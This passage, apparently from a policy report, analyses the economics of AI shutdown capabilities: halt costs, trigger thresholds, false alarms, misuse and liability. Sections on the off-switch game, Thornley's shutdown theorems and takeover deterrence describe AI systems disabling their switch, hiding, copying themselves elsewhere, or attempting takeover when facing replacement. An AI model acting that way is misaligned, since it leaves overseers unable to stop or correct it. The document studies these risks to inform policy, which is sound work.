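Falling back to an older model is more promising when the danger comes from an ability that only the new model has, or from a fault in its training. It does little when the cause is a stolen password or a badly configured tool that both versions can use. Developers can find out in advance how much of a service the older model would preserve, but not which kind of fault they will face.

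### When a halt can kill people

A halt can cause deaths if hospitals, emergency services or power grids depend on the system. Suppose a hospital network uses it to decide which scans doctors read first, and a halt delays care for 100,000 patients. If the delay raises each patient's risk of death by one in 10,000, ten more people die on average. At $10 million per statistical life, these deaths add $100 million to K. About 17 deaths per halt would reduce the base case's net benefit to zero.

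For a power grid, part of the loss can be estimated from the value of lost load. If operators lost an AI system that balances supply and demand and had to cut off 10 gigawatts for an hour, the loss would be about £170 million at the British figure. That excludes any deaths, such as those of people on ventilators, because the survey asked households and small firms only about their own inconvenience and costs. The loss could be close to zero if the operators can still balance the grid by hand, and much larger if nobody has practiced doing so for years.

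Preparation reduces these costs and may also make a timely halt more likely. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more willing to authorize drastic measures when they know the resulting harm will be manageable, and recommends backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine for the most extreme cases. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary halt. If tested backups cut K to $600 million and raise the chance that someone acts on a real event from 0.8 to 0.9, the base case's net benefit increases from $10 million to $54 million a year. Those backups would therefore be worth up to about $44 million a year.

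## Deciding when to act: false alarms and wrongful use

The cost of a halt also determines how sure staff need to be before they order one. If halts were free, staff could order one at every alarm. Because each halt costs $1 billion, they need some evidence first, though probably less than most people would expect.

### The trigger threshold

Suppose staff think an alarm has a probability p of being a real event. A halt then averts p·w·f·L on average, and it costs K whether or not the alarm is real. Halting is better than doing nothing when p·w·f·L is greater than K, so the trigger threshold is:

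p* = K/(w·f·L)

In the base case, a halt during a real event averts $21 billion on average (0.7 × 0.6 × $50 billion). The threshold for halting the service is therefore 1/21, or about 4.8%, and staff who act at exactly that level of suspicion will be wrong 20 times out of 21. The standing cost doesn't affect the decision because the developer has already paid it.

Cheaper actions need less evidence. If slowing the system costs $200 million and works as well as a halt, the threshold for acting falls to about 1%. For an 18-day halt costing $2.4 billion, it rises to over 11%.

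If a halt would avert less than it costs, the threshold is above 100%, and no amount of evidence can justify acting. The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about Anthropic's argument that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities. If they could, attackers could have switched models, and f was close to zero. With an f of 0.05, an 18-day halt in the base case would avert only $1.75 billion, less than it costs, even if staff were certain an attack was under way.

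The AI Kill Switch Act lists events that would allow an order, rather than setting a probability threshold. Anadolu reports that these events include a system hiding its actions from monitors and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people. Past harm is an imperfect guide because a halt can only prevent future harm. Concealment is a more useful trigger in this respect because it can occur before any damage. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear when a shutdown would be justified.

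### Waiting for better evidence

The formula compares halting now with never halting, but staff can usually investigate first. Whether to investigate depends on how fast the harm is growing.

If an alarm has a 10% chance of being real and comes at the point in the doubling example where a halt would avert 60% of the loss, halting at once is worth $1.1 billion on average. An hour's check that showed whether the alarm was real would avoid a needless $1 billion halt nine times out of ten, saving $900 million on average. In a real event, the hour's delay would add about $590 million of damage, 70% of which an immediate halt would have averted. Because only one such alarm in ten is real, the delay costs an average of $41 million. The check is clearly worth making, and would be even if it had only a 5% chance of exposing a false alarm.

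If the damage doubled every hour instead of every day, the same check would cost about $1.4 billion on average, so staff should halt the service immediately. A half-hour check, the limit OpenAI set for its own research, would still be worth making if it exposed at least 64% of false alarms.

Suppose a one-hour check always gives the right answer. If damage doubles daily, staff should halt without checking only when p is above about 71%. If damage doubles hourly, that threshold falls to about 7%. A single threshold for all alarms would therefore be wrong for many of them.

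### Why most halts can be false

Only about 14% of activations in the base case are genuine (0.008 out of 0.058 a year), mostly because harmful events are rare.

An event begins on about one day in 18,250. Suppose a monitor catches half of these events and raises a false alarm on one ordinary day in 1,000. It would then produce 0.365 false alarms and 0.01 real ones a year. Fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real, so staff shouldn't halt the service on an alarm alone. If they investigate, then halt in 80% of the real cases and about one in seven of the false ones, the results match the base case's numbers.

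Acting on these alarms is still worthwhile. It averts $168 million of losses a year and costs $58 million in activations, leaving $110 million before the standing cost. That surplus would fall to zero at about 0.16 false activations a year, or one every six years. At that rate 4.8% of activations are genuine, which matches the trigger threshold because the average activation then averts only as much loss as it costs. Including the standing cost lowers the break-even rate to 0.06 a year, barely above the base case's 0.05.

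A sound policy can also look bad in hindsight. Over 50 years, the service would average two or three false halts and have a 67% chance of no genuine halt.

Agreeing on which halts were false can be hard. Anthropic wrote that it had received no report of a Fable 5 jailbreak that led to harm, so the June suspension would count as a false activation under the definition used here. But the government was trying to prevent an attack, and a preventive halt can be reasonable when no harm is under way. An analyst who estimates φ from past halts first needs a rule for classifying such cases.

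### Making the detector more sensitive

Staff can catch more real events by acting on weaker signals, but this also causes more false activations. The next table shows an illustrative trade-off, with the rest of the base case unchanged.

| Chance of detection (d) | False activations a year (φ) | Genuine share of all activations | Genuine share of those added | Net benefit a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
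| 0.3 | 0.01 | 32% | – | −$14m |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 24% | 14% | $8m |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 14% | 5% | $10m |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 9% | 3% | −$8m |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 5% | 2% | −$76m |

The 4.8% threshold applies to the fourth column. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 is a mistake because only 3% of the extra activations are genuine, even though 9% of all activations still are. An analyst who looked only at the average would make the detector too sensitive. The best setting also depends on the stakes. If L were $100 billion, the threshold would be half as high, and 0.6 would be the best of the five values of d.

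Factories and power plants have long faced the same trade-off. Their safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading passes a limit. Engineers call a shutdown without a real hazard a spurious trip. In March 2008, a reactor at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down for 48 hours after an engineer updated the software on one office computer. Krebs (2008) reported in The Washington Post's *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that the update had reset data on the control system and that the safety system treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water.

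Engineers reduce unnecessary shutdowns by requiring more than one sensor to detect a problem. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of real events and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. If two of three sensors must agree before a shutdown, the system misses only 2.8% of real events and gives a false alarm on 0.03% of ordinary days. This works only if the sensors fail independently. Three AI monitors built on the same model might all miss the same attack or all raise a false alarm over the same harmless event.

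Trading halts on stock exchanges are a less encouraging comparison. Exchanges sometimes stop trading in a company's shares so that investors can absorb news. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), Lee, Ready and Seguin compared these halts with similar periods of continued trading. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than in the comparison periods, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The exchange may have halted trading over the most unsettling news, and matching periods by price movements can't fully correct for that. But the result is a good reason to judge a halt partly by what happens after the restart. If an AI service restarts with its fault unrepaired and a backlog of tasks, the shutdown may only have delayed some of the harm it seemed to prevent.

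### The switch as a hazard

Some critics think a shutdown capability would itself be dangerous. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner op-ed by lawyers and technologists, attributes the push for kill switches to science fiction scenarios, such as a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control, is attacking the power grid and has locked out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. The op-ed argues that a switch wouldn't solve the problem its supporters worry about but would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and that regulation should concentrate on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

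If the operators are locked out, w is close to zero, but anyone who steals access to the switch can still use it in an ordinary year. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* develops this argument, calling a mandatory switch a backdoor (a deliberately built weakness) in systems that banks, power grids and water companies may come to depend on. Its example is the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that gave officials guaranteed access to private communications.

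The flaw that Matt Blaze described in 1994, in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. CyberScoop writes that a flaw found that year let unauthorized parties exploit the backdoor, which makes the example look stronger than it is. For AI, the equivalent of Blaze's flaw would be a switch that fails when officials need it, rather than one that outsiders can use.

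Lieu (2026) defends kill switches as ordinary equipment in *AI is already too powerful*, mentioning that people can remotely erase a stolen iPhone. But the wrong people can use such a control even when it works as designed. In 2012 hackers took over the journalist Mat Honan's Apple account and used the remote erase feature to wipe his phone, tablet and laptop, as he recounted in Wired.

A government with authorized access to a switch could still misuse it. The Next Web notes that the House bill would give the power to order shutdowns to an administration that had already blacklisted Anthropic from federal use, after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Critics fear that such a power could become a political weapon. It might also work as a threat. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,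 describes the possibility of another shutdown as a risk to the company's plans to sell shares to the public. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Its motives are hard to know, but counting activations would miss any influence that the threat of a shutdown had.

### Adding wrongful use to the equation

Until now, a hijacker's halt has counted as a false activation. It deserves its own term because someone who wants to do damage can choose the worst moment, such as a day when rival services are down. Let μ be the number of wrongful uses a year and H the loss from each, and let φ cover only honest mistakes. The net benefit becomes:

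N = λ·d·a·w·f·L − (λ·d·a + φ)·K − μ·H − S

If H is $2 billion, one wrongful use every 200 years would cancel the base case's $10 million margin. Real events lead to an activation only once every 125 years, so misuse has to be rarer than proper use to avoid a net loss. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the measure is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" or to cause problems nobody can anticipate. If he is right that misuse would be more common than proper use, the base case has a net loss.

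But μ should include only misuse that the capability makes possible. The operator of a hosted service can already turn it off, so an attacker with the right passwords could too. Under the House bill, the company would operate the controls, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers. A standby capability adds speed and convenience, since a tested switch that stops everything at once is easier to abuse than a collection of separate controls. Lieu points out that the US government took Fable 5 offline using a trade rule never designed for AI emergencies, so the risk of political misuse isn't zero even without a new law.

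### Limiting wrongful use

Lieu's main reply to critics is that the bill calls for graduated action, but a thief with stolen passwords won't follow that rule. To protect against sabotage, the developer has to build the limits into the controls. For example, one person might be able to slow the service, but a full halt would require several approvals. If slowing the service costs $200 million, one stolen account could then do at most $200 million in damage.

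Slashdot describes a proposal to have several parties approve risky AI training runs, and the same idea could apply to halts. Suppose each of three officials has a 1% chance a year of having their credentials stolen and misused, and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If any one of them can order a halt, the chance of wrongful use is about 3% a year, and with H at $2 billion, the base case has a net loss of about $50 million a year. If two must agree, the chance of wrongful use falls to 0.03% a year. Fewer than two officials would be reachable in 2.8% of real emergencies, but the base case would still have a net benefit of about $5 million a year.

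This protection depends on the officials being independent, just as voting among sensors depends on the sensors being independent. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order. All three serve the same president, so consulting one another offers little protection against political misuse. Approval by a judge or an independent board would offer more, but could take longer.

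Reviewing a halt after it begins avoids that delay, and an unjustified halt can still be ended quickly. On the earlier estimates, a one-day halt costs $160 million and a five-day halt $1 billion, so a prompt review could prevent most of the loss. But the reviewer can also be wrong, and lifting a justified halt would let the harm resume.

Compensating users for a wrongful halt, like refunding them, transfers the loss without reducing it, so its value comes from its effect on the decision to halt. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but faces no penalty for a needless halt has reason to act on almost any alarm. If the official's agency instead had to pay K for each false halt, and gave full weight to the harm a halt would avert, it would act when p·w·f·L exceeds (1 − p)·K. In the base case, this means acting when p is above about 4.5%, which is very close to the correct threshold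 of 4.8%. An agency that gave more weight to the payment than to the harm would wait too long. A developer that has to refund its customers after every mistaken halt runs the same risk.

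## How developers, users and AI systems respond to the switch

The base case uses the same inputs whether or not anyone holds a shutdown capability. But people who know they can halt a system may deploy it more boldly or rely on it differently, and a capable enough system may interfere with the switch. Because the base case has a margin of only $10 million a year, even small reactions can change whether the capability is worth having.

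### Who bears the losses

The trigger threshold of 4.8% is right for someone who counts everyone's losses, but a developer mostly counts its own. Suppose the developer bears the whole $1 billion cost of a halt, because it has promised to compensate its customers, but would pay for only a tenth of the harm from a real event. Halting during a real event would save it an average of $2.1 billion instead of $21 billion, so it would do best to halt only when an alarm has at least about a 48% chance of being real.

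If k is the developer's share of the activation cost and h is its share of the harm, its private threshold is:

p* × k/h

| Share of activation cost (k) | Share of harm (h) | Developer's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 48% |
| 100% | 4% | Never halts |
| 20% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 100% | 1% |

Users bear most of the cost of an ordinary halt, so the 20% rows are probably more realistic than the 100% rows. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but little of the cost of a halt would use the switch too readily.

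A threshold of 48% would prevent most false activations but also some justified ones. Suppose it cuts φ from 0.05 to 0.005 and halves a, the chance that someone acts on a detected event, to 0.4. The base case then goes from a net benefit of $10 million a year to a net loss of $25 million.

Equal shares lead to the right decision on the day of an alarm, but they don't give the developer enough reason to buy the capability. If the developer received a tenth of the averted loss and paid a tenth of the activation costs and all of the standing cost, it would lose $89 million a year.

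### Liability, orders and indemnity

Liability raises h by making the developer pay for more of the harm. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. This liability would apply when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would also void contracts that shift the developer's liability to other companies, since such contracts lower h.

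Even strict liability can't make a developer pay more than it has. In the doubling example, damage reaches $20 billion by the time of the halt in the base case. A developer with $20 billion in assets would already be bankrupt, so liability would give it no further reason to prevent the remaining $30 billion of damage.

*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends mandatory insurance for certain uses of AI and larger punitive damages to address uninsurable catastrophes. Insurance helps with the bankruptcy problem only up to the policy's limit. Punitive damages could help by making developers pay extra, while they still can, for smaller accidents that might have become disasters.

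Another possibility is a shared fund that could pay victims when a bankrupt developer can't. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws models of pooled compensation from vaccine injuries and nuclear energy. Such a fund would do little to change the threshold at which a developer uses the switch unless the developer had to contribute more after failing to halt a dangerous system.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability, no-fault compensation, and immunity from liability in return for safeguards such as outside audits. A legislature could offer immunity to developers that maintain a tested switch. That might persuade them to pay the standing cost, but it would also make them slower to use the switch. If immunity halved the developer's share of the harm from 10% to 5%, a threshold of 48% for using the switch would rise to 95%.

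A regulator with the power to order a halt could stop an AI system even when its developer has an incentive to keep it running. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations for such a power in November 2026. The state would use it when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. An order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News). The recommendations aren't binding, and California does not have this power today.

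Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. If they took this to require that a catastrophe be more likely than not, their threshold would be above 50%, slightly higher than that of the developer who bears a tenth of the harm. The wording on loss of control could let them act at a lower probability, because there can be compelling evidence of a 5% risk.

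A regulator also has to hear about the problem in time. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the AI Kill Switch Act has the same deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast. The event in the doubling example would be over before then, since it lasts only ten days. California's panel would shorten the deadline to 48 hours, but the damage in the example would still quadruple in that time.

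Developers may also struggle to predict when officials will act, and so be unable to prepare customers for an order. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the Fable 5 order exposed enormous government power over frontier AI with no coherent legal standard for using it.

An indemnity for mistaken halts changes k, the developer's share of a halt's cost, instead of h, its share of the harm. If the government repaid 90% of the cost of every halt, justified or not, a developer that bore a tenth of the harm would have the correct threshold of 4.8%. The payments would average about $52 million a year at the base case's rate of use, but they would only transfer the cost to taxpayers.

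Repaying only mistaken halts is harder to get right. If the government covered their full cost, the developer would gain by halting on any alarm, however weak. The correct repayment rate would be about 94.5%, and no real scheme could be that precise. To collect the money, a developer might also report a maintenance halt as a mistaken safety halt.

Experts in the Delphi study by Romanosky and colleagues were not very hopeful about any of the legal measures they considered. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising categories, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They became more skeptical about the feasibility of most measures as the study went on.

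These results favor measures that help people notice danger over measures that force a halt, but they date from January and February 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, and the politics have since changed. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with legislators on "real shutdown authority", and the state's attorney general has sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

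### Whether a switch encourages risk

A developer that can withdraw a model within minutes may release it after less testing. Economists call this offsetting behavior, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk and so cancel some of its benefit.

Most of the evidence on whether safety measures lead people to take more risks comes from cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that US car safety rules hadn't reduced road deaths because drivers in safer cars took more risks, including risks to pedestrians. Later researchers have been less pessimistic. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied US seat belt laws and found that belts reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that wearing them made people drive more carelessly.

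Brakes are a closer parallel to a shutdown switch. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) studied a Munich taxi fleet in which some cars had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. Those cars had about as many accidents as the others, and observers found their drivers took more risks. But taxi drivers use their brakes all day and soon learn how late they can brake. The developer in the base case halts its service about once every 17 years, so any extra risk-taking that offsets the switch's benefit would have to come from deliberate choices, such as approving a release because someone can always withdraw it.

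Even a little offsetting would matter. In the base case, $832 million of expected loss a year remains with the capability in place, and riskier deployment would increase all of it. If harmful events became just 1.2% more frequent, the extra harm and halts would cancel the $10 million net benefit. If they became 20% more frequent, expected harm would be as high as without the capability.

Riskier deployment can also benefit users, who get a useful product sooner. A developer that bore all the harm would have reason to weigh these benefits properly against the harm, but one that bore only a tenth of it would take too many risks even without a switch. A switch could make this worse.

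Nobody appears to have measured offsetting behavior for AI shutdown capabilities. Some evidence suggests that companies don't wait for a switch before they deploy agents. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% of organizations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. If so many companies are willing to go without a switch, having one may not change their behavior much.

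### Whether a switch encourages preparation

A switch could also make customers more careful if they believe the developer would use it. A business that expects its AI provider to halt the service one day has a reason to find out which of its processes depend on the service and to test an alternative. With tested backups, the base case's net benefit was $33 million a year, but the analysis should credit the capability only with backups that customers wouldn't have built anyway.

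Security executives quoted by ITPro advise companies to avoid depending on one provider. Some also expect a switch to increase AI use, because customers could verify a control instead of relying on a vendor's assurances. These are opinions from companies that sell security products. They also partly conflict, since a reassured customer may see less need for a backup provider.

If greater use raised both L and K by a tenth, the equation would give a net benefit of $21 million a year, twice the original figure, because there would be more harm to avert. But the remaining expected harm would also rise, from $832 million to $915 million. The extra use could still be worthwhile. At the illustrative $500 million a day that users get from the service, a tenth more use is worth up to $18 billion a year. An analyst therefore has to compare the whole situation with the switch to the whole situation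 without it, instead of applying the equation to whichever level of use the switch produces.

### The off-switch game

An AI system that pursues a goal competently may have a reason to disable its switch, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because most goals are easier to achieve if the system stays on. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a system would have a reason not to disable the switch.

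In the game, a robot is considering an action that has value U for a human. The robot doesn't know U, but the human does. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero) or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human.

A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U,0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Without asking, the robot can get the average value of U by acting, or zero by switching itself off. Its gain from deferring is:

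E[max(U,0)] − max(E[U],0)

Suppose there is a 90% chance that U, the action's value to the human, is 10 and a 10% chance that it is −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (9 − 5). If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 9 on average, a gain of 5. If the human is rational, the gain can't be negative, and it is zero when the robot is already certain whether the action is good.

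But if the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whatever the value of U, the gain falls to 5 − 14e. It reaches zero when e is about 36%, and above that the human is better off if the robot bypasses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. With their error formula, the gain in this example lasts until the human blocks about 44% of good actions and allows about 22% of bad ones.

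Deferring to a human who misses every bad action but never blocks a good one is useless to the robot, but not harmful. Only a human who blocks good actions can give the robot a reason to resist. In the base case, staff wrongly halt the service on only about one day in 7,300 and fail to act on 60% of real events. With those error rates, the gain from deferring in the example would still be about 2, even though about 86% of halts are false.

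The result depends on several assumptions:

- The robot's aim is the human's benefit and nothing else.
- The robot is unsure what benefits the human.
- Asking costs nothing, and there is only one decision.
- The robot can't learn about U in any other way. If it could, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

Later papers have changed some of these assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes the human has limited rationality and finds that uncertainty is necessary, but may not be sufficient, for the robot to leave the switch alone. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, because the robot keeps asking the human and gets too little done (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, 2017).

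The assumption that the human knows everything relevant matters most for a hosted agent, which may have read thousands of files that no employee has seen. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side have private information. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system the computer runs. An AI assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

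| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. The person's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2, which gives an overall average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about modern code, which could crash the computer, and runs legacy code without asking, since the worst outcome there is mild. So even an assistant that shares the aims of a perfectly rational person can have a good reason to bypass the switch.

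Giving people more information doesn't reliably solve this. If the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person only some of the missing information can make the best policy less deferential, even though it never lowers the pair's expected payoff. A developer that improves its monitoring may therefore get better results overall while its system avoids the switch more often.

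In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems that don't assume a system shares people's aims. Under conditions that look innocuous, systems that prefer their shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and systems discriminating enough to be useful will often have some preference about whether it is pressed. The more patient a system is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later.

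These results are about idealized agents, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a real system is to resist. But they show that w, the chance that a halt works, may depend on how the developer built the system as well as on the switch. In the base case, the net benefit would disappear if resistance defeated about 6% of the halts that would otherwise succeed.

### When rivals have no switch

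Competition can discourage a developer from holding a capability even when the whole industry would benefit from it. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an accident at either of two firms makes customers distrust both. A capability costs its holder $100 million a year and prevents accidents that would cost each firm $60 million a year. If only one firm ever halts its service, it also loses $50 million a year in business to its rival. If both firms hold the capability, these gains and losses of business cancel out.

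| | Firm B holds the capability | Firm B doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A holds the capability | A gains $20m, B gains $20m | A loses $90m, B gains $110m |
| Firm A doesn't | A gains $110m, B loses $90m | Both get $0 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Firm A is $90 million better off without the capability, whatever firm B does, and the same is true for firm B. So neither has it, although both would be better off if they both did.

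The $50 million only moves from one firm to the other, but it also raises the private trigger threshold, because a firm that expects its customers to leave during a halt will want stronger evidence before ordering one.

Technical trade-offs could increase the pressure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect systems that let people turn them off will probably generate less value. Thornley worries that if developers can't make systems both useful and easy to shut down, they will build ones that are merely useful. If a rival's less controllable product also worked better, the firm with the switch would lose customers during normal operation as well as during a halt.

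Customers could change the result by paying for safety. If having a tested switch raised a firm's sales by $100 million a year, each firm would do better with a switch, whatever its rival did. Customers would need to be able to tell a tested switch from a mere promise of one. Legally requiring both firms to have a switch would also work, but the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt systems that cost $100 million or less to train, so a covered firm could still face exempt rivals.

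### Whether a switch deters a hostile system

Gruetzemacher suggests that credible containment could deter an AI system from trying to take control. A system planning a takeover would have to account for measures that might defeat it, and the threat of a drastic shutdown would be more believable if people had prepared for its side effects. He applies this only to adversarial systems, since a system that causes harm by accident has no plan to abandon. The argument is plausible, but he offers no model or data to support it.

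Whether containment deters a takeover attempt depends on the system's chance of success and on what it would lose by failing. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, continued normal operation at 10 and a failed attempt at zero. It would attempt a takeover only if the chance of success were above 10%, so containment that reduced this chance from 20% to 5% would deter it. But if the developer were about to replace the system, normal operation might be worth only 1 to it, and a 5% chance of success would be enough to justify an attempt. Gruetzemacher notes that systems about to be replaced may take significant risks.

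Deterrence also requires the system to know about the capability and expect people to use the capability. The same knowledge would help it plan around the switch, by disabling it first or hiding until it had copied itself elsewhere. A developer could then face fewer attempts but detect a smaller share of them. If λ fell by a tenth and d fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the base case's expected harm would fall by about $53 million a year, compared with $83 million if d stayed at 0.5.

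Even so, deterring 10% of harmful events would save about $84 million a year if detection stayed the same, including the cost of the halts avoided. That is half the loss the capability averts by stopping events. But if hostile systems caused only a tenth of harmful events, the capability would have to deter every one of those events to save that much.

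## Break-even analysis and the case for a legal requirement

Most of the estimates so far have depended on λ, the yearly rate of harmful events, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. In break-even analysis, the analyst instead calculates how high λ would have to be for the capability to pay for itself, then judges whether a rate that high is plausible. That judgment is still partly a guess, but an easier one. Someone who can't say whether λ is 0.005 or 0.05 may still be confident that it is above 0.001.

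Setting the net benefit to zero in the main equation and solving for λ gives the break-even frequency:

λ* = (φ·K + S) / (d·a·(w·f·L − K))

The numerator is the average yearly cost of false activations and upkeep, which is $150 million in the base case. The denominator is the average saving from each harmful event, minus the cost of halting the service. Only L, the loss from one event, varies in the next table.

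| Loss per event (L) | Average saving per event | Break-even frequency | Chance of an event within ten years at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | −$383 million | None | – |
| $5 billion | $440 million | One in 3 years | 97% |
| $13 billion | $1.8 billion | One in 12 years | 57% |
| $50 billion | $8 billion | One in 53 years | 17% |
| $500 billion | $83.6 billion | One in about 560 years | 2% |

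If each event costs only $100 million, a full halt never pays for itself, and more frequent events increase the net loss because each one can lead to another $1 billion halt. The $13 billion row matches the estimated worldwide cost of the CrowdStrike crash. The capability would pay for itself from events of that size alone only if a single AI service caused one about every 12 years.

A clean record can help in judging whether these break-even rates are realistic. In the earlier example, ten comparable services run for three years without a serious event. The chance of such a record is less than one in 25,000 at the break-even rate for $5 billion events, 8% at the rate for $13 billion events, and 57% at the rate for $50 billion events. The record would practically rule out the first rate and count against the second, but it would be only weak evidence against the rates for larger events. The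 argument for being able to halt a whole service therefore rests mainly on events that cost tens of billions of dollars or more.

An analyst who tests each row separately can wrongly reject the capability, though, because a service can face events of every size. Suppose a service causes a $13 billion event every 50 years, a $50 billion event every 100 years and a $500 billion event every 2,000 years. Each event is rarer than its own break-even frequency, but the capability would save about $157 million a year across all three, slightly more than the $150 million needed to break even.

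### Break-even analysis in homeland security

US agencies faced a similar problem after the attacks of September 2001. They could estimate what a new security rule would cost travelers and businesses, but not how many attacks it would prevent. *Circular A-4* (2003), the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, recommends break-even (or "threshold") analysis when an agency can't quantify important benefits.

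One early application concerned a rule that required people entering the United States by land from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or an equivalent document. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Willis and LaTourrette (2008) used a commercial insurance model to estimate the yearly loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion. They calculated that the rule would have to prevent 7% to 13% of that loss to break even. If the true risk were half as high, the rule would have to prevent 14% to 26%.

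The base case can also be solved for effectiveness instead of frequency. Its expected loss is $1 billion a year and its total costs are $158 million, so the capability has to avert at least 15.8% of the loss to break even. With the assumed values of d, a, w and f, it averts 16.8%. Solving for effectiveness is more useful to a developer that can measure its own response in drills but can't measure the threat.

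Break-even results can also make a policy look absurd. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) calculated that the increase in US security spending since 2001 would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the attempted car bombing of Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day, to be cost-effective. That number depends heavily on the size of the attack, and the same spending would have to stop far fewer attacks on the scale of September 2001.

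The base case's break-even frequency ranges from one event in 3 years to one in 560 years, depending on L. An agency that wants a rule can present only the largest plausible attack, and an opponent only the smallest, so an analysis of a shutdown capability should include several sizes of event and explain why each is realistic.

### RAND's studies of AI risk measures

RAND has since applied this reasoning to AI in Jackson and Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025). RAND summarizes it as a cost-benefit logic for working out "what must be true" for prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. The subtitle lists industrial accidents caused by AI, "9/11s" and extinction events. The summary doesn't single out shutdown, which would count as a form of response.

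Jackson says the scenarios come from analogies with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, and puts even the most expensive well below a national or global catastrophe. Their costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more, so only the largest would reach the roughly $2.4 billion needed to justify a full halt in the base case.

A RAND study from March 2026, *Reality Checking a Major National R and D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, concerns spending on research rather than on a staffed switch, but research could make a switch more valuable. Suppose a $1 billion program led to better monitors that raised d from 0.5 to 0.6 at five services like the one in the base case. Each service would gain $32 million a year, so the program would pay for itself in a little over six years, before discounting.

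Another RAND study, Vermeer and Jackson's *Internet Cutoff Switches as a Local Emergency Response for Damaging Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), is about disconnecting an area from the internet, whereas a developer's switch stops the model at its source. A cutoff could help when copies of a system are running outside the developer's control and an ordinary halt has no effect. It would also disconnect everyone else in the area, so its activation cost would need a separate estimate.

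### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

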